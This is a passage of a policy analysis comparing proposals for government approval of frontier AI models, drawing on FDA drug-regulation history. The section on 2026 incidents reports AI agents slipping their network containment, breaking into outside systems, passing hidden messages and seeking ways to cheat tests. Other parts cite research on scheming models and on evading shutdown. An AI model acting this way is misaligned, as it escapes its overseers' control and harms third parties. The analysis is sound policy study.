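ARI would also give a few senior officials an emergency power to halt development, internal use or release, or to recall a model. An order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This requirement would stop officials from blocking a model for long on a vague suspicion, but the power would do little about a dangerous model if poor tests had missed the danger. The whole scheme would end after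 nine years unless Congress renewed it.

| | Anthropic, June | Amodei, November | OpenAI, June | ARI, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, plus over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | A frontier company starts to train, use internally or release a new frontier model | Public release of one of the most capable models, with the threshold still to be set | At least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $100 million a year in training costs |
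| **Tester** | The developer, then a government agency or authorized private evaluator | Government agencies or licensed private testers, plus evaluators inside the company | CAISI before release; certified private assessors at intervals | Government examiners, with accredited private verifiers possibly added later |
| **Decision-maker** | Government | Government, through a set administrative process | Developer | Regulator; senior officials and then a court in emergencies |
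| **Power to block** | Yes, for the four risks | Yes | No | Yes, through halts under the safety framework and emergency orders |
| **Stages covered** | Release | Training, internal use and release | Release; the periodic assessments also look at internal use | Development, internal use and release |

### Government examiners or private testers

Amodei leaves open who should do the testing. A government agency could do it, as in aviation, or the government could authorize private organizations and inspect their work, an arrangement he calls "regulatory markets". Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would test models before release and private organizations would carry out periodic assessments.

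The government has classified intelligence, experts on biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers. It lacks access to the models, the newest testing methods and enough people who know how to use them. Khan argues that the government could acquire all three. There are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster to set up than a new private testing industry, and more independent of the developers.

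ARI agrees that the government should conduct the examinations alone at first, because no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet. It expects the number of examinations to outgrow the government's capacity as developers, models and risks multiply. In a second phase, the government and one accredited private verifier, chosen by the developer, would each examine the company for each risk. In a third phase, two private verifiers would conduct most of the examinations, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. The government would still conduct some in every phase, and it alone would judge whether the safety frameworks were adequate.

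When a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator has a conflict of interest, because wanting to be hired again gives it a reason to be lenient. Under Anthropic's framework, each developer would hire its own evaluator, although the government would set standards for evaluators. ARI would send developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit the share of a verifier's income that could come from one company, and rotate verifiers periodically.

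The case for starting with government testers is stronger because there are so few developers to examine. That case depends on Congress giving the agency enough money to recruit specialists. OpenAI proposes faster hiring, competitive pay and temporary government posts for researchers, which would help whichever plan Congress chose.

### Are the companies writing their own rules?

The most detailed plans come largely from companies that the rules would govern. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a National Review post, Terry (2026) describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own rules on all frontier companies. When the June plan appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance and of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

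Amodei wrote in June that people are worried about AI because the risks are real, and he rejects the idea that their concern is a marketing problem. He argued that when companies are open and the public responds with concern, democratic accountability is working as it should. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) added that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture. OpenAI answers that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

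Anthropic has also adopted some of its proposals voluntarily. In November it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers wholly inadequate. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The gap also supports Amodei's case for a law, since a company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that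 do not.

Some of his terms would be strange choices for a company that only wanted protection. He wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could usually be stricter, and he would not let companies escape liability by complying with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. OpenAI would also preserve liability but wants the federal system to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress removed state laws before CAISI had working tests, neither system would be in effect.

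Khan also criticizes the influence companies would have over the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of recursive self-improvement with developers and other experts, so companies would help design the tests they must take. The annual audits would check whether a company had followed a safety framework it wrote itself. Khan argues that officials need to be able to develop their own policy, because merely approving a company's proposal would not be democratic in spirit.

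ARI accepts that developers have the deepest technical knowledge and should advise the regulator, but it would let the regulator alone set the final standards. Developers would still have some influence, because ARI chose its list of risks with their current testing abilities in mind. The standards could therefore omit a danger that companies have not learned to test for.

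## The case against requiring approval before release

Opponents of approval think a company should not need an official's permission to release an AI model. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made an early version of this case in 2023 in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. The AI Now Institute quotes their warning that such rules are a recipe for "technological stagnation".

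The dispute revived in 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only after they had been "proven safe", like a drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a follow-up to the 2023 post, responded to him. Other opponents include the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and David Sacks, who was White House AI czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers.

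### The two errors

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a good one. Unless its tests improve, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose 100 products apply for approval and 10 of them are harmful. The regulator's test catches 8 of the harmful ones and wrongly fails 9 of the 90 safe ones. With a stricter pass mark, it catches 9 harmful products but wrongly fails 27 safe ones. The stricter mark stops one more harmful product and holds back 18 more safe ones, so it is worth adopting only if the harm from that one product would be more than 18 times the benefit of the average safe one.

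*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that the FDA pays too little attention to the harm caused by delaying useful treatments. People blame the agency when a drug has an unexpected effect, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who die waiting for a treatment. The essay's main example is propranolol, a beta blocker that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year, but it doesn't name the experts.

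Seidman argues in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that Congress has reinforced this bias. People injured by an approved drug can testify at a hearing, and reporters will cover it. People whose lives would have been saved by a drug that was never approved usually can't be identified. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find any congressional hearing in its history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticized approvals had been too frequent to count.

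The bias may be weaker for AI. A company with a blocked model can complain loudly, and its customers will know what they are missing. Delay can become visible in medicine too. In 1988, more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA for access to experimental treatments.

The bias toward identifiable victims can also lead to too little protection. As Seidman points out, people will spend almost any amount to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little per life on making mines safer. The victims of a future AI catastrophe are as hard to identify as the patients who die because a drug's approval was delayed. Officials could therefore be too lenient about catastrophic risks, especially when a popular product is waiting for approval.

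### What drug regulation cost

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of drug approval is economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 amendments, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not previously sold) in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966 and 76 from 1967 to 1971.

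Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to earlier demand for medicine, such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then projected how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments, and attributed the whole shortfall to them.

Peltzman also looked for the benefit of keeping useless drugs off the market. If companies had been fooling doctors with exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug should have dropped as doctors gained experience with it. He compared demand shortly after introduction with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before 1962.

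Peltzman estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million a year through fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was about $250 million to $350 million a year. He was less certain about safety, but suspected that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major advances.

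The FDA answered that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate also included drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson had a better objection to the use of market demand, which was that doctors often prescribed drugs that experts thought they should hardly use. If doctors were poor judges of a drug, steady demand for it did not show that it worked.

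A more serious problem is that Peltzman blamed the law for the entire shortfall. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) lists other possible causes. Researchers might have exhausted the easier discoveries, or thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law.

To separate these causes, Grabowski and his coauthors compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Using the British decline to estimate what would have happened in the United States anyway, they found that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. This was more than a third of the total increase,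 so the amendments were expensive but did not cause everything Peltzman attributed to them.

The pharmacologist William Wardell supplied the medical evidence that Nelson had demanded. He compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost to side effects. In 1974, the head of the FDA's drug bureau withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans were not missing any useful drugs. FDA staff told Seidman that one suspicious official had been able to hold up heart drugs, and that the agency had approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972.

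### What faster review did

These studies concern a law that required more evidence, while later research examined the effects of faster FDA review under the same standards. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two-thirds of the decline to the law and its renewal.

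*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Its extreme upper bound for the harm is about 56,000 life-years, based on drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. That bound leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings, but the gap is large enough that the benefits of speed probably outweighed the harm.

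Deadlines can still lead to worse decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals clustered just before the FDA's deadlines. The drugs approved then later had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from advisory committees suggested that reviewers had cut short their final discussions, including those about labels and risk management. FDA officials had disputed an earlier paper with related findings. Carpenter and his coauthors acknowledge that deadlines could do more good than harm.

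The user-fee evidence supports opponents' claim that delay is harmful, but the FDA reduced the delay while keeping its power to reject drugs. An AI agency with enough reviewers might do the same, though one with too few reviewers and a short deadline could repeat the FDA's rushed approvals.

### Ninety days for a model and for a drug

A fixed-length review takes up a larger share of a product's useful life when that life is short. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts the life of an AI model at 10 to 15 months, and its lead over rivals can be much shorter. By comparison, a drug company that filed for a 20-year patent and then spent 8 years getting to market would still have 12 years of patented sales.

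| Product | Useful time | Share taken by a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Model that leads its rivals for 4 months | 4 months | 74% |
| Model with a short life | 10 months | 30% |
| Model with a long life | 15 months | 20% |
| Patented drug | 12 years | 2% |

The FDA's standard 10-month review takes up about 7 percent of a drug's 12-year life. A 90-day review would take up about 30 percent of an AI model's 10-month life. The FDA's review would have to last more than three and a half years to take up as large a share.

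These percentages measure a company's loss if its rivals do not have to wait. If every leading developer faces the same review, each model is released 90 days later and the developers' relative positions stay the same. The public's loss is also smaller than the table suggests, because people can keep using the previous model. With one new model a year, they would spend about three months of each year one generation behind. The developer can also use some of the 90 days for tests it would have run anyway.

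Reviews may take longer than the law intends. The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days to evaluate an application, but according to Grabowski and colleagues, the average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. An AI review that overran by the same proportion would last more than a year, and the model would be obsolete by the time it ended. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) cite Chilson's observation that developers recently released six models in three months. They consider it an open question whether the government's testing center could handle so many at once.

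### Delaying the defenders

Delay is particularly damaging when a model can prevent harm. For example, hospitals and banks can use a model that finds software vulnerabilities to fix their systems. While they wait for an approved model, attackers may get a similar one elsewhere.

A limited release answers much of this objection. The developer could give the model to vetted defenders first and keep it from the general public until the review ended. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* itself endorses early access for cybersecurity defenders. But somebody has to choose the defenders, and a small hospital is less likely to be chosen than a large software company. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that organizations left out may be less prepared for new attacks.

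### Large companies and regulatory capture

Approval also tends to favor large companies. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* says Anthropic or OpenAI can afford lawyers, tests and months without sales more easily than a startup can. Opponents are suspicious of Sam Altman's support for licensing in 2023 because an established company may gain more from keeping out rivals than it loses by complying.

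A size threshold can spare small companies, but it has to keep up with the technology. In October 2026, Sacks criticized a bill he said Anthropic had written for covering models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. He warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, although he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). If Congress kept the financial test from Anthropic's June framework, the burden would fall mainly on companies that can afford it.

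A threshold does not prevent regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The AI Now Institute supports stricter rules but shares this fear, warning that an AI agency could fall into "check-box certification", where companies complete the paperwork without becoming safer.

Regulatory capture can be hard to identify even in hindsight. In the 1970s, FDA managers sidelined medical officers who took an adversarial approach to drug companies, and critics accused the managers of serving the industry. A 1977 government investigation confirmed the sidelining and found some improper contacts with companies, but it concluded that the managers had acted on their own belief that the agency should approve drugs more readily.

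### Political favor and punishment

The Cato Institute worries more about politicians than about companies. An administration that can block a model can punish a developer it dislikes, along with the developer's employees and investors. The danger is greater for AI because people use models to produce political and artistic expression.

Cato's main example is the White House's use of export controls in 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable for several weeks. Cato calls this "a licensing system in disguise". No statute required approval before release, but Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public never learned what standard the model had failed to meet.

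The example also supports a formal law. Cato opposes FDA-style approval but concedes that a process set by Congress would give companies published reasons, a way to appeal and some protection against abuse. It wants Congress to pass clear rules limited to significant risks. Frazier and Rozenshtein go further and argue that those who defeat careful rules now will get "indiscriminate and panicked" ones after an attack. Politicians can punish a company with or without an approval agency, so companies' protection depends on how easily a court can overturn an unfair decision.

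### Approval and free speech

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compares requiring approval for a language model to prior restraint, a government ban on expression before publication. American courts are far more hostile to such bans than to penalties after publication. The FDA rarely faces this objection when it refuses to approve a drug, because drugs, unlike language models, do not produce writing on subjects such as politics.

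*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A rule controlling the release of weights might therefore survive a First Amendment challenge that would defeat a ban on publishing the underlying methods.

The outcome of a free-speech challenge would also depend on why the agency refused approval. An agency that blocked a model because it could guide someone through making a pathogen would have a stronger case than one that objected to the model's opinions. A requirement like the social-bias test in *Certified Safe* would be much more open to challenge. Amodei's plan to restrict the veto to four dangers avoids most of this problem.

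### Rivals abroad

An American veto would not stop a Chinese company from releasing a model in China or publishing its weights for anyone to download. In May 2026, Sacks reportedly objected even to a voluntary government review because it could turn into a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead.

People denied a reviewed product may also turn to an unreviewed one. Mulligan (2021) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that studies of the FDA are incomplete if they ignore patients who, while waiting, try potentially unsafe treatments outside the agency's control. Companies waiting for an American model might likewise use a foreign one that nobody has tested.

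A developer waiting for approval to release a model could still use it internally and train the next one, so a short review would slow sales more than research. The review could also reveal weak security before a rival stole the model. The argument about China is stronger against long reviews and against rules that stop training or internal use. Even then, a country can reduce the risk of accidents from its own models without binding other countries.

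### What opponents would do instead

Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without either an approval process that overrides liability or an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from December 9. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the company was careless. The EU is adding this to the assessments its AI Act requires, so it is not relying on liability alone.

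Liability works best when the harm is easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company can lose only the $1 billion it is worth, so it expects to pay at most $1 million. A company worth $1 trillion could pay in full. Liability therefore restrains small developers least and does little about a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

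Opponents also support voluntary testing, shared technical standards, sharing information about threats, and quick government action against specific dangers. These measures delay releases less, and developers have already agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center examine models before release. But a developer can leave a voluntary program or ignore its results, and has the most reason to do so when the results are bad. Disclosure laws would at least let the public know when this happens.

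Wardell, a critic of slow approval, wanted the FDA to release drugs earlier, but at first only to doctors or hospitals able to monitor patients closely. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits proposed a similar "conditional release" in the 1970s. Wardell's proposal is close to the limited release of an AI model. This approach shortens the wait for some users, but an official still decides when everyone else gets access.

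### What evidence would help decide

Researchers could study AI approval in the same way as they have compared American and British drugs. If one country requires approval and a similar one does not, they could compare how long model releases are delayed, how many new companies enter the market and how often serious incidents occur. They would need to allow for models that cross borders, as Grabowski and his coauthors had to do for drugs.

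Opponents would have the better case if reviews regularly overran their deadlines and led to few changes, or if models blocked in one country proved harmless in another. It would also count in their favor if fewer new developers entered the frontier, or if refusals followed political disputes more closely than test results.

The case for a veto would be stronger if reviewers repeatedly found serious dangers that developers had missed, or if developers released models despite such findings. To check this, an agency would have to publish how long each review took, what it found and what the developer changed. Recording what the developer had planned before the review would also help, since a danger the developer was already fixing does not show that the veto was needed.

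## The case for gates before training and internal use

A gate at release can't prevent harm that a model causes before then. Supporters of earlier gates think a frontier model can do serious damage while it is still inside the company that built it. A thief who copies its weights gets a working model without the safeguards on the developer's servers. A model that staff are testing or using can attack other computers. It can also speed up research on its successor, while the public may not know that either model exists.

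### Models that never leave the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025), a paper from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, points out that the version of a model a company uses internally may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers get. The company can also use it for AI research, where skilled labor is scarcest.

A company that automated its research could gain a lead over its rivals and use it to pull further ahead, so it might keep its best model to itself. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use a growing number of advanced systems only internally, possibly for their entire time in service, in which case a release gate would never apply to them.

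Their main worry was a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. If such a model did AI research, it could gain access and resources and might take over the work of safety researchers. They also worried that a company could gain enough power, unobserved, to undermine democratic institutions. They were making predictions, and they acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how companies used their own models.

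In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. He runs one of the companies developing frontier models, so he has an interest in how people see its progress, but he also sees internal research that outsiders cannot.

Existing law imposes few requirements during this period. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current rules require little disclosure about internal use and attach most obligations to external release. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. A regulator could try to apply that wording to internal use, but a company could dispute the interpretation in court.

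### Where the harm arose in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They entered some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Many copies of it, working as separate agents, exchanged messages and looked for ways to cheat on their tests. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

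A release gate could not have stopped this, because OpenAI would have had no reason to submit the model for approval. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied some private data from Hugging Face. But approval to sell that model would not have covered internal tests with reduced safeguards.

An earlier gate would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents started leaving messages during training in May, and late that month an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and saw that agents had accessed the internet, which was forbidden. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its importance, and testing resumed. Agents began to break into Hugging Face around July 10. If the law had required OpenAI to report the internet access and stop until a regulator had reviewed it, there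 would have been about six weeks to act. That rule would still have depended on the team recognizing what it had seen. A single approval before training began would probably have missed the problem, since the behavior developed during training.

The Claude incidents arose during safety testing. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in July and August in which Claude models had entered real outside systems. This happened during tests with a partner organization, because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

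A release gate could have prevented these cases only if it also regulated how developers run their tests. Without such rules, a gate could increase the danger, because a regulator assessing how well a model can hack will require more such tests.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent got past its network restrictions during training and sent questions to a public chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the behavior within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

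A release gate would not have applied here because the model was unfinished. A gate before training might also have failed. OpenAI had a safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". An official who only read the safety case could easily have accepted it, but one who first made the company attack its own network restrictions might have found the gap.

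None of these incidents caused a catastrophe. Amodei concedes that the July incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, but the incidents show that a model can harm outsiders before its release. They provide much less evidence about theft or faster AI research.

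### Permits, internal rules and a ban

The Center for AI Policy, a research organization in Washington, drafted the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) for Congress to adopt in whole or in part. The draft combines permits with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The revised version, *Model Legislation* (2025), bases permits on independent private audits.

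Hardware monitoring would help officials notice a large training run that lacks a permit. A refusal before training also costs the company less than one after it has paid for the run. The training authorization in *Certified Safe* is a similar gate.

Apollo Research's proposal starts at internal use and is directed first at companies. Before staff could use a highly advanced model, the company would test whether it schemes and whether people could control it if it did. The company would also set written rules for who may use the model and for what. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise those decisions, and the company would give selected government agencies a description of the model's abilities and safeguards.

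Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in industries that handle dangerous materials, particularly biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides. Risk evaluations and limits on internal access recur in those industries. The plan Stix and colleagues propose leaves the decision with the company, so it is not approval regulation, but a legislature could require the same checks and let a regulator judge the results.

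Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most far-reaching proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 3, 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command.

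The bill would ban superintelligence, with no approval process. The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

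The bill's definition of human-level ability is a serious weakness. Current models outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work, so the ban might cover products on sale today, depending on which tasks the agency counted. With penalties this severe, developers would need a much more exact definition. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

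The sponsors base their case for acting partly on broken promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office, they point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if safety fell behind. They add that none had taken meaningful steps to honor this. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had announced on August 18 that it would pause some training for two weeks, although OpenAI itself chose when the pause would end.

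### OpenAI's private gates

OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had determined that Astra, then unreleased, presented a Critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said its new security measures would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20 percent.

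In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a fuller system that divides a model's life into three stages. According to 日本時事新聞, the system requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main checks and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no internet connection | Network barriers, constant monitoring and a central way to stop work |
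| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model, then filters against misuse and continued monitoring |
| Outside release | Customers' work and systems | More safety tests, published results and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

Before release, access to a model grows most when employees start using it. To prepare for this step, OpenAI replays records of its employees' coding work and observes how the new model behaves. When it prepares for release, it reviews the warnings from internal use, much as a drug company uses early trials to plan later ones.

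These stages resemble government gates, but the company that wants to launch the model also decides whether it passes. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and said companies should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) found no assurance that companies would do so.

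OpenAI's system is good evidence that a company can run checks at several stages and still release models, but weak evidence that a company would accept a long delay while its competitors kept going. Staff use can also reveal problems that an earlier check missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure and how the company then paused access. A gate before internal use therefore needs to come with the power to suspend that use later.

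### Objections to earlier gates

Before training there is no model to test. Officials can examine security, the monitoring plan and the behavior of the previous model, but they can only forecast what the new one will do. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that some abilities have appeared suddenly, which makes such forecasts less reliable. Officials therefore cannot certify an untrained model as safe, but this is a weaker objection to a gate at which they check only whether the company can protect the weights and contain the model.

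Regulators could also put a second gate partway through training, when there is a model to test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The July incident shows what such a gate might catch. In a run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that complex cheating and serious unauthorized communication had become more common during training. But it found this afterward, using monitors it had improved with hindsight, and reviewers partway through training would have needed to know what to look for.

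Another objection is that inspection inside a company is intrusive. Officials would see unfinished work, and because researchers change their models so often, approving every version would involve the government in daily decisions. The companies have weakened the first complaint. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting the kind of outside evaluators he later wanted the law to require. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups, including Apollo Research and the evaluator METR.

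These programs do not show how burdensome required approval would be, because an official who can stop the work burdens a company more than an evaluator it invited. A law could reduce that burden by requiring approval only when a company first uses a significantly more capable model, which is also when Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply.

Each additional person with access could also leak trade secrets, such as a training method, or, much worse, help someone steal a model. OpenAI's pilot gives assessors a secure place to work on its premises and includes cooling-off periods and publication rules. Such measures can keep files on site, but assessors will still remember what they learned. *Certified Safe* recommends strong information and personnel security at the regulator as well.

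A regulator that collected every frontier company's training plans would be an attractive target for spies. It could reduce that risk by examining the most sensitive material at the company and keeping only its conclusions. This would work better for approving internal use than for approving training. Officials reviewing internal use mostly need test results and access to the model, while an application for a training permit may describe the data and methods that competitors most want to copy.

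## Whether AI models meet the conditions that drug approval relies on

Every version of staged approval assumes that officials can tell which model they are approving, who is responsible for it and what harm to look for. Drug regulators usually can, because of conditions that took decades to develop. Carpenter and Ezell list six: an identifiable product, identifiable firms, known harms with usable probabilities, tests the regulator can see, development that is hard to hide, and an industry structure that supports the other five. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

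### What counts as one product

A drug application concerns a particular molecule. Every patient takes the same compound, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients and apply them to the next one. The law also defines terms such as "investigational new drug", so a company knows when it has something to register.

After approval, a frontier model's developer can train it further or give it new tools. Customers can also retrain it on specialized data, combine it with other models or write software that helps it plan long tasks. The resulting system may be more dangerous than the version officials tested.

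Some changes also take very few resources. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), an earlier draft of the joint analysis, discusses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. A 4,096-by-4,096 grid contains about 16.8 million parameters. A typical adaptation might train two thin grids with a total of 65,536 parameters, about 0.4 percent as many, and add their product to the original grid.

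If every adaptation counted as a new product, the regulator would have so many to review that it could easily miss a dangerous one. But a dangerous adaptation would escape review if adaptations never counted as new products. The definition also affects the evidence, because an incident involving an earlier version may reveal little about the current one.

The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that contain generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for ideas in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not set policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device rather than the general-purpose model inside it. But another company may update that model, so the FDA asks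 how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates, for example through contracts or technical controls.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that current rules require new checks after release when a device's design changes, but generative AI may change continuously or perform worse over time without any distinct change to trigger them. The discussion paper suggests repeating tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of the output. A frontier AI regulator could do the same, but it would have to choose what to test without the stated medical purpose that narrows the FDA's task.

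### One approved model and five later changes

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from *Certified Safe*, has approval for public use through its developer's website and programming interface. Its training took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Over the next year, five things happen:

1. The developer makes small weekly corrections, for example so that Heron refuses fewer harmless questions.
2. The developer trains Heron further, using half as much computation as the original run, and it becomes much better at finding software vulnerabilities.
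3. The developer lets Heron browse the web and run programs, without changing its parameters.
4. A biotechnology company retrains Heron on laboratory data through the developer's service, using a thousandth of the original computation.
5. Another company links 500 copies of Heron into a team that works unattended for days.

Lawmakers could adapt three existing rules to decide which changes need new approval, though none of them is an approval rule for frontier models.

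The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training computation. Further training by the original developer never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

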